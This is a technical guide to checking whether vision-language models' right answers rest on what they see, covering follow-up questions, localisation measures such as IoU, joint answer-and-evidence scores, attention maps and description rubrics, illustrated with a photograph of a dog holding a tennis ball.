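| Four options | Is the object in the dog's mouth a ball, a stick, a glove or a rope? | 25% |
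| Open question | What is in the dog's mouth? | Low, unless one answer is very common |
| List | List every object in the photograph. | Low, if wrong entries count against the model |

A single yes/no question names the object it asks about, which gives the model a strong hint. It also rewards a model that tends to say "yes". Pairing a question whose answer is "yes" with one whose answer is "no" solves the second problem. MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, includes such a pair for every image, and part of its score counts an image only if the model gets both right (*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, 2025). A model that always says "yes" would get zero on that part. The question whose answer is "no" should name something plausible, because a model can reject "Is there a piano in the dog's mouth?" without seeing the photograph.

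An "unknown" option gives the model an alternative to guessing. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) uses one alongside ordinary yes/no questions about objects, and also includes open-ended questions about the same objects. A tester who adds this option should record "unknown" separately from a wrong answer, because a model that answers "unknown" when asked what is in the dog's mouth has not made a false claim about the image.

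The tester needs to write new options for multiple-choice follow-ups, because reusing the original four would repeat the clue that only C mentions a colour. The new options can also target a particular misreading. To catch a model that mistook the yellow buoy for a ball, the tester could ask whether the dog's mouth holds a ball, a stick or a shoe, or is empty. A model that saw only the buoy should choose "empty".

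Open questions avoid these clues but are harder to mark. The answer "a toy" is true of the tennis ball but too vague to show that the model recognised it. The tester should decide in advance which answers count, as with the rubric for justifications.

Asking a model to list the objects in the image avoids hinting that something is in the dog's mouth. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) asked models to list all the objects in a photograph, using a fixed set of categories. They preferred this to yes/no questions because models reported fewer objects that were not there. InternVL3.5-8B named the target object in 83.3% of cases, and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B did so in 58.1%.

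Their marking rule counted an answer as correct if the object's name appeared anywhere in it. That was adequate for their purpose, but a model could get full marks by listing every permitted category, so a tester should also count the wrong entries. Omissions are ambiguous too, since a model that lists the dog, the jetty and the water may have detected the ball but left it out as a minor detail. The tester can ask for a list first, then ask about the dog's mouth if the ball is missing.

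Models can also guess the contents of a list from the scene. To control for this, Schaumlöffel and colleagues edited each target object out of its photograph and kept only the cases in which a model named the object before the edit but not after it. Of 6,403 objects, 2,248 passed this check for all three models. For the rest, at least one model either missed the object in the original or still named it after the edit.

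The format matters less if the tester also runs every follow-up without the image. When Pythia answered a main question correctly, it also got the sub-question right 71.7% of the time, and this rose to 76.2% after Selvaraju and colleagues trained it on their sub-questions. But on a version of the sub-questions balanced to remove common-answer biases, the figure fell from 75.7% to 74.6% after training. The apparent improvement in consistency may therefore have come largely from learning which answers were common.

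### A fresh session or the same conversation

A follow-up question can be asked in a fresh session, where the model receives only the photograph and the follow-up, or in the same conversation, where it also has the original question, the four options and its own answer. In the same conversation, a model that chose "a yellow tennis ball" could answer "What is in the dog's mouth?" by repeating that option, without using the photograph. The experiments in which researchers swapped the image partway through showed that some models rely strongly on their earlier text. A right answer in the same conversation is therefore weak evidence that the model saw what was in the image.

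Long reasoning can also cause false fails. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) placed statements about the image at different points in a model's reasoning and measured how well the model judged them. As the reasoning went on, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell to about 0.5, which is random guessing. After training designed to improve this, the score stayed around 0.9. A model that fails a follow-up at the end of a long conversation may do better if asked in a new prompt.

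The drawback of a fresh session is that the model processes the image again for a different purpose. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026), a study of how models learn visual concepts from a few examples, used a separate prompt to find out which shapes, textures and patterns models recognised. It warns that these may not match the features a model relies on when it classifies an image directly. Similarly, asking about the dog's mouth can itself lead the model to the ball.

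A fresh session is still the better default for follow-up questions. Asking them in the same conversation is a useful extra check, because a wrong answer there is harder to dismiss. A model that chooses the tennis ball and then answers that the dog's mouth is empty has contradicted an answer it could have repeated.

Any follow-up should come after the original question, because asking it first may change the answer being tested. On a set of 500 questions, the self-questioning model, which worked through sub-questions first, corrected 69 of its baseline's errors but got 42 questions wrong that the baseline had got right. The new errors were concentrated on simple questions, such as those about colour. Some of these changes may come from the model's training, but a tester who asks the follow-up first cannot assume that the original answer would have been the same without it.

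### Genuine accuracy

MMEvalPro, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, includes follow-up questions in its score. It uses 2,138 multiple-choice questions from three existing tests: MMMU (university subjects), ScienceQA (school science) and MathVista (mathematics with figures). Annotators added two multiple-choice questions to each original question, one about the image and one about the knowledge needed for the solution. The score, called genuine accuracy, is the share of these triplets in which the model answers all three questions correctly.

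| | Original questions right | Genuine accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People (graduate students) | 72.74% | 62.89% |
| GPT-4o with images | 64.71% | 30.06% |
| GPT-4o without images | 52.97% | 8.07% |
| Random guessing | 31.33% | 2.54% |

The figures are averages over the three parts. Without the images, GPT-4o kept most of its ordinary score but lost nearly three quarters of its genuine accuracy, so the extra questions made the benchmark much harder to pass from text alone.

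It would be a mistake to conclude that only 30.06% of GPT-4o's answers were grounded, or that the other 34.65 points were all coincidence. The model could fail a triplet because of the knowledge question, which tests something other than perception. Huang and colleagues also report how often a model got the perception question right when the original was right. They call this perception consistency, and it makes it possible to leave the knowledge question out. On the MMMU part:

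original and perception questions both right = 54.85% × 63.33% = 34.7%

The same calculation gives 64.9% for ScienceQA and 29.6% for MathVista, and the average is 43.1%. The perception question alone therefore lowers GPT-4o's score from 64.7% to 43.1%, and the knowledge question accounts for the remaining 13 points. For people, the perception question lowers the score only from 72.7% to 67.8%.

Even the 43.1% score includes some lucky passes. Without images, GPT-4o got 38.75% of the perception questions right on the MMMU part, 46.87% on ScienceQA and 37.22% on MathVista. Random guessing would have got somewhat more than a quarter right. A tester has to correct such a score for false passes before using it to estimate how many answers are grounded.

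### What a right answer said about perception

On the MMMU part, GPT-4o did barely better on the perception questions when it had answered the original question correctly. It got 63.33% of them right in those cases, compared with 63.07% overall. People got 93.56% right when their original answer was correct, compared with 80.65% overall. If GPT-4o's correct answers had come from seeing the facts in the follow-ups, a correct original answer should have gone with a higher follow-up score for it too.

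The overall figure already includes the questions with right original answers, so comparing right originals with wrong ones is clearer. Let a be the accuracy on the original questions, P the share of perception questions right overall, and R the share right where the original was right. The share right where the original was wrong is then:

W = (P − a × R)/(1 − a)

For GPT-4o on the MMMU part, this is (63.07 − 0.5485 × 63.33)/0.4515, or 62.8%. The full results are:

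| Part | Who answered | Perception question right, original right | Perception question right, original wrong (calculated) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | GPT-4o | 63.3% | 62.8% | +0.6 points |
| MMMU | People | 93.6% | 68.1% | +25.4 points |
| ScienceQA | GPT-4o | 77.2% | 78.9% | −1.7 points |
| ScienceQA | People | 90.0% | 81.9% | +8.1 points |
| MathVista | GPT-4o | 53.6% | 61.9% | −8.2 points |
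| MathVista | People | 95.7% | 75.0% | +20.7 points |

GPT-4o shows no clear benefit on any part, although the sampling error on MMMU is about ten points either way, so a modest link is possible. The human figures are less certain. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 60 MMMU questions and about 100 from each of the other tests. If so, people got only about eight of the original MathVista questions wrong. The difference on MMMU is large enough that it is probably real.

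One explanation is that GPT-4o's answers did not depend on the perception that the follow-ups tested. Its scores on the original MMMU questions support this, since it got 46.09% right without images and 54.85% with them. After subtracting the 26.04% expected from guessing from both scores, its score without images was 70% of its score with them. In ScienceQA, Huang and colleagues judged that 43.08% of the questions did not need the image. A failed follow-up on such a question reveals little about how the model reached its answer, except that it could have done so without the image.

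The other explanation is that the follow-ups tested facts the original questions didn't depend on. Huang and colleagues describe the follow-ups as prerequisites for the original questions, but under the written guide, annotators only had to write a perception question related to the content of the image. The checkers looked for ambiguous wording, faulty options and wrong answers. Neither group had to confirm that the original answer depended on the fact in the follow-up.

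In one published example, GPT-4o solves a geometry problem using the rule that one angle equals 90° plus half of another. On the perception question, which is how many triangles the figure contains, GPT-4o miscounts. Applying the rule doesn't require counting the triangles. The miscount could indicate poor perception of the figure, but GPT-4o might still have solved the problem by reading the relevant angle correctly.

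People who answered the original MMMU question correctly nearly always passed the follow-ups, which suggests that the follow-ups measure something relevant. But five graduates took the test, and if Huang and colleagues pooled their answers, differences between the graduates could by themselves produce a correlation, because a careful or knowledgeable person would tend to get both questions right even if neither depended on the other. This problem can't affect GPT-4o's results, which all come from one model.

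Both explanations probably apply. A tester could separate them by repeating the comparison only on questions that the model gets wrong without the image. If the model then does better on the follow-ups when its original answer is correct, text cues were hiding the link between the two. If there is still no link, the next step is to check whether the follow-ups ask about the relevant facts.

### Newer models

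The GPT-4o results are now a historical baseline. The leaderboard on the project's page, *Calibrating Multimodal Benchmarks Towards Trustworthy and Efficient Evaluation*, covers models from GPT-4o's generation and earlier. According to Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 89% on MMMU-Pro, the harder successor to one of the three tests behind MMEvalPro. We cannot infer the genuine accuracy of today's best models from higher scores on the original questions, because those scores do not measure how often a model would also pass the follow-ups.

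Kanade and Ganu took 150 pattern puzzles from intelligence-style tests and wrote a perception question for each, such as how many triangles the figure contains. They gave the models the two questions in separate prompts. In several cases, a model solved a puzzle but got its perception question wrong.

Kanade and Ganu's best-known result comes from reading the model's reasoning, not from its answers to the follow-ups. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 41% of the puzzles, and its reasoning contained a perception error in 29% of those right answers. The 29% therefore measures how often right answers came with inaccurate justifications. The sample is also small. The percentages fit 18 errors in 62 right answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 41%.

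Ding and colleagues' results for newer open models show that a model can perceive a fact without using it. When they asked Qwen3-VL-8B to draw a box around each counted part of the altered animals and objects, such as every leg of a pig, it drew the right number of boxes in 28.6% of the images. When they asked for the number, it was right in only 4.2%. Even when the boxes were right, the answer was wrong more than nine times out of ten, usually because the model gave the number that the animal or object normally has.

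On an ordinary photograph, the same behaviour would produce a false pass. Shown a pig with four legs, the model could answer "four" from memory and then count the legs correctly when asked to look for them. Both answers would be right, but the first would not have come from the image. The risk is greatest when the follow-up asks about something anyone would expect, so follow-ups about unusual details are more informative. If the dog were holding a green tennis ball with a patch of felt missing, describing the patch would be much better evidence that the model could see the ball than answering "yellow".

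## Asking the model where the evidence is

A model that answers "a tennis ball" to a follow-up question may have seen the ball in the dog's mouth, or it may have mistaken the yellow buoy behind the dog's head for one. The tester can tell which happened by asking the model to mark the evidence in the photograph, because a model that relied on the buoy should mark the water.

This is a localisation follow-up. It comes in five formats:

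| Format | What the model gives | What the tester needs for marking |
|---|---|---|
| Named region | A choice from a list, such as "left half" or "right half" | The correct region |
| Point | One pair of coordinates | An outline of the evidence |
| Box | The coordinates of two opposite corners | The true box |
| Mask | Every pixel that belongs to the evidence | The true mask |
| Time span, for video | A start and an end, such as 4 to 7 seconds | The true start and end |

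Naming a region is the easiest format for the model and the easiest to pass by luck, since a random choice between two halves of the image is right half the time. Masks are the hardest format, and most general-purpose models do not produce them, so the tester has to send the model's description of the object to a separate program that draws the mask.

The wording of the request can reveal what to look for. "Where is the tennis ball?" names the object, so a model that chose C from the wording of the options can now search for a ball and find it. "Mark the smallest part of the image that shows your answer is right" reveals less, but it only makes sense in the same conversation, where the model still has its answer. That is a drawback for most follow-ups because the model can repeat its earlier answer, but doing so doesn't help much here because the answer contains no coordinates.

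### Measuring how close a location is

The usual measure for boxes and masks is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area shared by the predicted and true regions/area they cover together

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the regions do not touch. Many tests count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Intersection over prediction (IoP) leaves out the parts of the true region that the model missed:

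IoP = area shared by the predicted and true regions/area of the predicted region

For time spans, lengths in seconds replace areas. In a pointing test, which is simpler still, the model passes if its point lies inside the true region.

Suppose the tennis ball fills a square of 40 by 40 pixels, and the model draws a box of the same size 15 pixels too far right and 15 too far down. The two squares share 25 × 25 = 625 pixels. Together they cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 625 = 2,575 pixels, so the IoU is 0.24 and the box fails. Yet the centre of the box is inside the ball's square, so the model would pass a pointing test if it pointed at that centre.

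Other boxes can have nearly the same IoU for quite different reasons:

| The model's box | IoU | IoP | Is its centre on the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right size, 15 pixels off in both directions | 0.24 | 0.39 | Yes |
| 20 by 20 pixels, entirely inside the target | 0.25 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 80 by 80 pixels, centred on the target | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Right size, 7 pixels off in both directions | 0.52 | 0.68 | Yes |

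All four boxes suggest that the model found the ball, but only the last passes at 0.5. This threshold is especially strict for small objects. For this ball, a box of the right size fails if it is off by more than about 7 pixels both horizontally and vertically, while for an object ten times as wide the limit is about 73 pixels. Pointing or a lower threshold is better for testing whether the model found the evidence when the exact outline doesn't matter.

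None of these measures records where a miss landed. A box on the buoy and a box on bare planks both have an IoU of 0 with the ball, but the first reveals a specific misreading. The tester should therefore outline the buoy too and count the boxes that land on it.

### Scoring the answer and the location together

NExT-GQA is a multiple-choice test about videos that average 44 seconds, with questions such as why someone did something or what happened next. The model must choose one of five options and give the time span that shows the answer. It passes an item only if the option is right and at least half of the span it gives falls within the labeled span (an intersection over prediction, or IoP, of at least 0.5).

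In *Chain-of-Glimpse*, Wu, Zha and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to pick out relevant objects step by step across the frames of a video, rewarding it for right answers and good evidence. The model chose the right option for 77.9% of the NExT-GQA questions, but gave both a right answer and an acceptable span of video for only 32.1%. The three earlier systems in the comparison scored between 17.1% and 28.2% on this joint measure.

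About 41% of the right answers came with an acceptable span (32.1/77.9). The other 59% were not all coincidental, because a span can contain all the evidence and still fail. If the evidence lasts 4 seconds and the model gives a 10-second span around it, the IoP is 0.4, which is too low to pass.

A pass mark also treats a near miss the same as a complete miss. *VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that gives partial credit. The benchmark has 1,157 questions about photographs, driving scenes, robots, scientific diagrams and geometric figures. The model answers in its own words, and a mask marks the evidence. A model judge scores each answer as right (1) or wrong (0), and its scores agreed well with people's on a sample of 250 (kappa 0.84).

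The mask score is the IoU when there is one region to mark. Where there are several, as in counting questions, the scorer pairs the predicted masks with the true ones so as to get the most overlap, adds up the IoUs and divides by whichever number of masks is larger. Two perfect masks for three ducks would score 2/3. Finally, the scorer raises any answer or mask score below 0.1 to 0.1 and takes the geometric mean:

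joint score = √(answer score × mask score)

The results for a single question look like this:

| Answer | Mask score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1.00 |
| Right | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Right | 0 | 0.32 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.32 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.10 |

The benchmark score is the average over all questions, multiplied by 100. The best of the 14 systems paired GPT-5.4-Thinking with SAM3, a program that outlines whatever a short text names. It answered 61.02% of the questions correctly and had a joint score of 45.53.

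The score of 45.53 is not the percentage of questions right on both counts, because a system with the same answers and no correct masks would still score about 23. With perfect masks, it would score about 73, so the actual score is a little under halfway between the two. To find the share of questions with both a right answer and a good mask, the tester would have to set a threshold and count them, as NExT-GQA does.

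Scoring the answer and mask jointly on each question is still useful, because a system can have respectable averages for both while rarely getting both right on the same question. In one example, several systems correctly answered that some stained-glass windows were circular, but their masks covered irrelevant parts of the image. In another, the systems marked a blue vehicle accurately and then gave the wrong answer about its position relative to a truck.

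### Places that a model can guess

Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle of the picture, so a model can often mark roughly the right place without finding the subject. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this effect. Their benchmark, Bio-VQA, includes 3,988 questions that ask a model to draw a box around the main animal in a wildlife photograph. Drawing the same average box every time, without looking at the photographs, gives a mean IoU of 0.415. Of the 18 open-weight models they tested, 12 scored lower.

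The correction for lucky answers also works here if the average box's score replaces the chance score. Qwen3-VL-32B had the highest mean IoU, 0.866, which becomes (0.866 − 0.415)/(1 − 0.415) = 0.77. The average of all 18 models, 0.401, becomes slightly negative.

A model can also guess video spans, particularly under the IoP rule, because a very short span passes whenever it falls inside the evidence, however much of the evidence it leaves out. Figures in *What You Ask is What You Ground* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2026) imply that the evidence takes up about a fifth of a typical NExT-GQA video, so a model that named a random instant would pass the location part about 20% of the time. If 77.9% of its answers were right, it would score around 16% on the joint measure, half of what Wu and colleagues' system achieved. Reporting IoU as well would expose this guessing, since the IoU of an instant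 is practically zero.

Seo and colleagues also found systems that gave almost the same span whatever the question was. For pairs of questions about the same video with little or no overlap in their evidence, they measured how much a system's two spans overlapped. The true spans had an average IoU of 21.3%, compared with 85.7% and 88.9% for the spans from two earlier systems, NG+ and CRA-GQA. These systems evidently defaulted to one prominent stretch of each video, yet they still scored 16.0% and 18.2% on the joint measure. Seo and colleagues' own system, GroundFormer, had an overlap of 28.2% and scored 21.5%.

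Their results also make it possible to check whether a good span goes with a right answer. Let a be the share of right answers, L the share of acceptable spans and J the share of questions with both. The span is then acceptable for J/a of the right answers and for (L − J)/(1 − a) of the wrong ones:

| System | Acceptable span when the answer is right | Acceptable span when the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
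| NG+ | 26.6% | 23.9% |
| TimeCraft | 27.7% | 27.9% |
| CRA-GQA | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| GroundFormer | 34.8% | 31.9% |

(The first three rows are for the smaller versions of those systems.) The link between right answers and acceptable spans is very weak. If right answers had usually depended on finding the right moment, acceptable spans should have been much more common among them. The weak link is unsurprising for NG+ and CRA-GQA, whose spans barely changed with the question, but the gap is only about 3 points for GroundFormer too. GPT-4o's answers to the perception follow-ups had a similarly weak link to its original answers. All four video systems are tiny by current standards, with 130 to 211 million parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models. Anyone who has the three shares for a newer model can repeat the calculation.

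As a safeguard, the tester can ask two questions with evidence in different parts of the same image or video. For the photograph of the dog, the second question could be about a coil of rope at the end of the jetty. A model that marks the dog's head both times is marking what stands out rather than the evidence for each question. The tester can also score each marked location against the evidence for the other question. A model that responds to the questions should score far lower this way than against the correct evidence.

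A model can also leave the image unmarked as a lucky guess. In 314 of the VISTAQA questions, what the question asks about is not in the image, and the right response is to say so and mark nothing. Across all the systems, 36.5% of responses to these questions had an empty mask, but well over half of those gave a wrong written answer. An empty mask alone is therefore poor evidence that the model noticed anything was missing.

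Even a correct location that nobody could guess doesn't show that the model understood what is there. Wu and colleagues describe a video in which their system correctly located a painter's cup of water and followed the painter's hand from frame to frame, but then answered that the water was for moistening the paint. It was for cleaning the brush. A model can also misidentify an object and still answer correctly. The question about the dog mentions its mouth, so a model can find the mouth, mistake the ball for a lemon, and still choose C. It would pass a joint test of answer and location. Only a classification follow-up, asking what the object is, would reveal the mistake.

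### Models that recognise what they cannot locate

A model may give the wrong location because it has trouble with the format. A tester can check for this with a control used in *IllusionVQA* (Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues, 2024). The models saw two drawings side by side and chose from four options to say where there was a geometrically impossible object, one that could not exist in three dimensions. The researchers used "left" and "right" because GPT-4V and Gemini-Pro, two leading models of the time, were not designed to draw boxes. When both models did badly, the researchers repeated the task with ordinary objects, showing two sports cars and asking which was a particular brand.

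| Model | Ordinary cars | Impossible objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 100% | 40% |
| Gemini-Pro | 100% | 43.5% |
| CogVLM | 49% | 28% |
| InstructBLIP | 30% | 24.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 29.3% | 24.8% |

Random guessing would score 25%, and people scored 100% on a sample of the impossible objects. GPT-4V and Gemini-Pro could say which side something was on, so their low scores on the drawings must come from difficulty recognising impossible shapes. We can't conclude the same about InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, because they scored close to the guessing rate on the cars too. They may not have known the brands, or may have been unable to handle two objects in one picture. An easier control, such as a car beside a bicycle, would have helped separate these explanations.

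For the dog question, the tester could first ask the model to mark several plain objects about as large as the ball. If it cannot mark those, its failure to mark the ball does not show whether it saw the ball. The objects have to be similar in size to the ball because a model that can draw a good box around a whole dog may still be 15 pixels off on something small.

In Bio-VQA, some models are much better at naming animals than at locating them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the second-best score of the 18 models for naming birds, 0.713 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its boxes around animals had a mean IoU of 0.308, well below the 0.415 of the average box. The two tasks used different photographs, but the contrast is large enough that a tester should not take a bad box as a sign that the model failed to recognise the animal.

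Some of the bad boxes reflected problems with instructions and formatting more than poor vision. All the models received the same instructions for writing a box, which may have suited some better than others, and replies that the scoring program could not parse counted as zero. Molmo 2-8B and Phi-3.5-Vision scored lowest because most of their replies repeated the example box in the prompt.

This is odd in Molmo's case, because it was the only one of the 18 models explicitly trained to point at things, and it did very well on a different kind of location task. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions about bird photographs, including which body part a drawn marker was on and which of the bird's eyes was visible. Molmo came first on both, scoring 0.743 and 0.746, and led the next model by 0.220 on the second. It came 15th at naming the birds. Testing only its boxes would have given the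 false impression that it could not locate anything.

Rayeed and colleagues took the answers in which a model had identified the correct body part and checked whether it had also chosen the correct side. Every model except Molmo, 17 of the 18, did no better than chance, and nine did significantly worse. Scores below chance suggest that a model systematically swaps left and right. One possible cause is that "left wing" normally means the bird's own left, which is on the right of the picture when the bird faces the camera. The researchers do not test this explanation, but a tester can avoid the ambiguity by writing "on the left side of the picture".

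When a second program draws the mask, it can introduce its own errors. While building VISTAQA, Nasr Azadani and colleagues found that SAM3 often failed to pick out one particular object from a text description and had difficulty with fine structures such as the parts of a cell. Their results for Gemini 3 seem to show this kind of problem. On questions whose evidence was in the image, Gemini 3 paired with SAM3 answered 70.34% correctly, the highest figure of any system, but its masks had an average score of only 13.75%. On questions about absent things, it correctly left the image unmarked 92.04% of the time. The pairing probably also returned no mask for many questions that had something to mark, perhaps because Gemini 3 asked for none or because SAM3 could not match its description. Gemini 3 seems unlikely to have missed the evidence behind most of its right answers.

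Before counting a failed location against a model, the tester should draw the box or mask on the image and look at it. Boxes copied from the prompt, swapped coordinates and empty masks are usually obvious. If a model cannot write usable coordinates, the tester can overlay a grid of lettered squares and ask which square contains the evidence.

### Attention maps and stated locations

A tester with access to a model's internals can also plot its attention weights over the image. People often read the resulting map as showing where the model was looking. Unlike a box, which the model produces in answer to a question and may get wrong, the map is a by-product of the model's processing that the tester has to extract and interpret.

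*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) compared attention maps with the true locations of 3,011 concepts in 1,000 images. The concepts ranged from colours and textures to objects, actions and spatial relations. Some of the masks marking their locations came from existing datasets and the rest from automatic tools, with three models voting on which masks to keep. The researchers wrote a fixed caption for each image that mentioned its concepts, gave the image and caption to the model, and recorded the model's attention to each part of the image at each concept's word. The models did not answer any questions, so *VIGOR* cannot show whether models attend to the right place when they answer correctly.

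Pointing accuracy is the share of concepts for which the spot with the most attention lies inside the true region. Average precision (AP) uses the whole attention map and is high if the true region gets more attention than the rest of the image. Among 26 open models, the best pointing accuracy was 38.7% and the best AP was 31.2. Random maps scored 5.7% for pointing accuracy and 5.8 for AP.

So attention carries some information about where the evidence is, but its peak was usually outside the evidence region. Pointing accuracy also depends on the size of that region. Random maps had a pointing accuracy of 1.8% for textures, materials and shapes and 17.3% for actions and spatial relations, whose evidence covers more of the image.

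Chen and colleagues define a model's rationale as the image evidence it used, but their scores do not establish their conclusion that current models often rely on the wrong evidence. Attention is only one way to extract a map from a model. The researchers chose it over two others because it agreed best with the true masks, which doesn't show that it best reflects what the model used. Agreement with the true regions also varied across the series of layers in which a model processes its input. It was highest in the middle-to-late layers and fell sharply near the end, so a tester who looked only at the last layer could wrongly conclude that a model had ignored the evidence.

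The clearest sign that stated locations and attention are separate comes from models with extra training in giving locations. Chen and colleagues compared three of them with the models they were built from:

| Model | AP before and after | Pointing accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| VLM-R1 (from Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | 27.5, 27.7 | 34.6%, 35.0% |
| Vision-R1 (from Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 28.4, 28.6 | 35.6%, 35.8% |
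| ViGoRL (from Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 28.4, 28.6 | 35.6%, 35.9% |

The training had almost no effect on attention. A model can evidently learn to draw boxes without much change in these maps, so a model that draws good boxes may still have poor maps.

Attending to the right place doesn't guarantee a right answer either. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes models that attended to the region with the evidence but still answered wrongly. This resembles the painter's cup example, except that the model's attention, rather than its stated location, was in the right place. The attention may have been too weak to affect the answer, or the model may have misread what was there.

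Across 16 models, VIGOR's AP score correlated with the average score on three tests of how well models avoid describing things that are not in the image (r = 0.70). More capable models could be better at both, so this does not show that better attention prevents such mistakes. The correlation is also across whole models, while a tester wants to know about a single answer.

For a single answer, an attention map is most useful for suggesting which part of the image to test. If the model chose C and its attention peaks on the buoy, the tester still has to remove the buoy from the image and ask again to find out whether the answer depended on it.

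## Asking the model to describe the image in its own words

A box or a point shows where a model locates the evidence, but not what it identifies there. To find out, the tester can show the photograph without the four options and ask for a description. The model could choose C just by rating a tennis ball as more plausible than a stick, a shoe or a bone, but it has to supply the object, the colour and the position itself to write that the dog has a yellow tennis ball in its mouth.

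Removing the options also makes a model much less likely to be right by guessing. When Kanade and Ganu turned their open-ended shape-counting task into a multiple-choice one, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 23.19% to 41.80%. Guessing alone could explain the rise, though they conclude that the model was exploiting cues in the options. If the new version had four options and GPT-4o guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it would score about 23.19 + 76.81/4 = 42.4%.

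### When to ask

The tester can ask for the description before or after showing the model the question, or can instead repeat the question without its answer options.

| Design | What the model has when it writes | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description before the question | The image | The question cannot suggest what to write | The model may leave out the decisive detail |
| Description after the question | The image and the question | The model is more likely to mention the decisive detail | The model can infer details from the question |
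| The question again, without options | The image and the question | A short answer is easy to mark | Some questions make no sense without options |

The question "What is the dog holding in its mouth?" implies that the dog is holding something. A model that has read it may write about a ball because dogs often carry balls. Without the question, the model may describe the jetty, the water and the dog's coat and never mention the mouth. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025) compared descriptions written with and without the question, using exam questions with images. GPT-4o wrote much shorter descriptions when it had the question, probably because it concentrated on what the question needed.

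The wording of the request matters too. In *CaptionQA*, a benchmark for image descriptions, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested requests for a very short description, a very long one, one "in detail", and one covering a list of topics such as objects and colours. They recommend simply asking for detail by default. For checking a single answer, a list of topics may be a good compromise, since it can prompt the model to describe objects and their positions without revealing the question.

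The model should describe the image after giving its original answer, because describing it first could change that answer. In *Seeing is not Enough*, three models had to identify the stage of a physical change from a photograph. Their average accuracy was 29.4% when they answered normally and 51.1% when the prompt made them state the visible evidence. On photographs of things being assembled, the same request made almost no difference (44.4% without it and 45.6% with it).

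### Choosing a rule and writing one

The largest published gaps between choosing and describing come from older models. Wu, Kim and Anderson (2024), in *GlyphPattern*, used 954 images in which the characters of a writing system fall into two groups. In one, the characters on the right all contain a loop and those on the left do not. In the multiple-choice version, the model chose which of four rules explained the grouping. In the free version it wrote a rule itself, and the researchers judged whether the rule was valid. They agreed closely on this, with kappas of 0.89 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Gemini-1.5. The figures below are for runs in which the models first saw three solved examples:

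| Model | Chose the right rule | The same, corrected for guessing | Wrote a valid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 40.5% | 15.9% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 53.7% | 38.3% | 8.4% |

Lucky guesses explain only part of the gap. Clues in the wording explain little of it, at least for GPT-4o, which scored close to chance when given the options and an empty image.

But writing a rule is also harder than choosing one. A model can choose by testing each of four rules against the characters and rejecting any rule that a character breaks. To write a rule, it has to find a property shared by every character in one group and by none in the other. It could perceive every character correctly and still not find one. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 wrote the kinds of rule that people write, about symmetry or enclosed spaces, but the rules usually didn't fit the images. So we can't treat the gap as the share of right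 choices that were coincidental. The comparison is fairer on the dog question, because choosing C for the right reason and describing the dog's mouth depend on the same fact.

### Options imply that one of them is right

If the dog's mouth were empty, a model with four objects to choose from would probably still pick one. Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *VisionTrap*, measured this tendency with 300 images of unreal things and five questions about each, all meant to have no answer. One question asks what a mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery running. The models could reply "5" to indicate that the question had no certain answer. They took the test once with four options, all of them wrong, and once without options. These are averages over the three types of image:

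| Model | Declined to answer, with options | Declined to answer, without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.5% | 59.1% |
| LLaVA-7B | 2.3% | 96.9% |

Every model declined more often without the options, but part of the difference may come from the prompt. The printed version without options still told the model to write an option number, and it mentioned only the number 5.

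A high rate of declining can also mean that the model declines everything. Without answer options, LLaVA declined 97.2% of a set of 1,000 ordinary, answerable questions, so its 96.9% rate of declining doesn't show that it noticed anything odd about the images. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined about 15% of the ordinary questions. A tester who lets a model say that it cannot tell what is in the dog's mouth should therefore also ask some easy questions about the same photograph and check that the model answers them.

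### A yes/no rubric for descriptions

Once the model has described the image, someone has to judge whether the description is correct. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) reduced this to one yes/no judgement, using 209 picture puzzles that can be described without giving away the solution. In one puzzle, an ice cube leads to a glass of water, and the model has to decide what a solid chocolate bar leads to. The answer is melted chocolate in a bowl.

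The prompt told the model to describe every panel and answer option as if to someone who could not see them, without working out the rule. The model then reasoned and answered in the same reply. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, compared the description with the puzzle image and with a reference description that people had checked. Its rubric was:

| Verdict | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Yes | The description correctly identifies the things shown, the panels and the answer options. Small omissions and differences in wording are acceptable. |
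| No | The description misidentifies, invents or leaves out things, or misunderstands how the panels are arranged. |

The judge had to ignore whether the description contained enough to solve the puzzle. The rubric does not define what counts as a small omission, but the verdicts were consistent in practice. The judge agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions (kappa 0.86), and a second judge from another company agreed with the first on 97.4%.

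Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report how often each model's description passed and how often its answer was right when it did. Their counts also make it possible to work out how often the answer was right when the description failed:

| Model | Descriptions that passed | Right answers when the description passed | Right answers when the description failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 12.0% | 13 of 25 (52%) | 43 of 184 (23%) |
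| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.2% | 90 of 130 (69%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 175 of 193 (91%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
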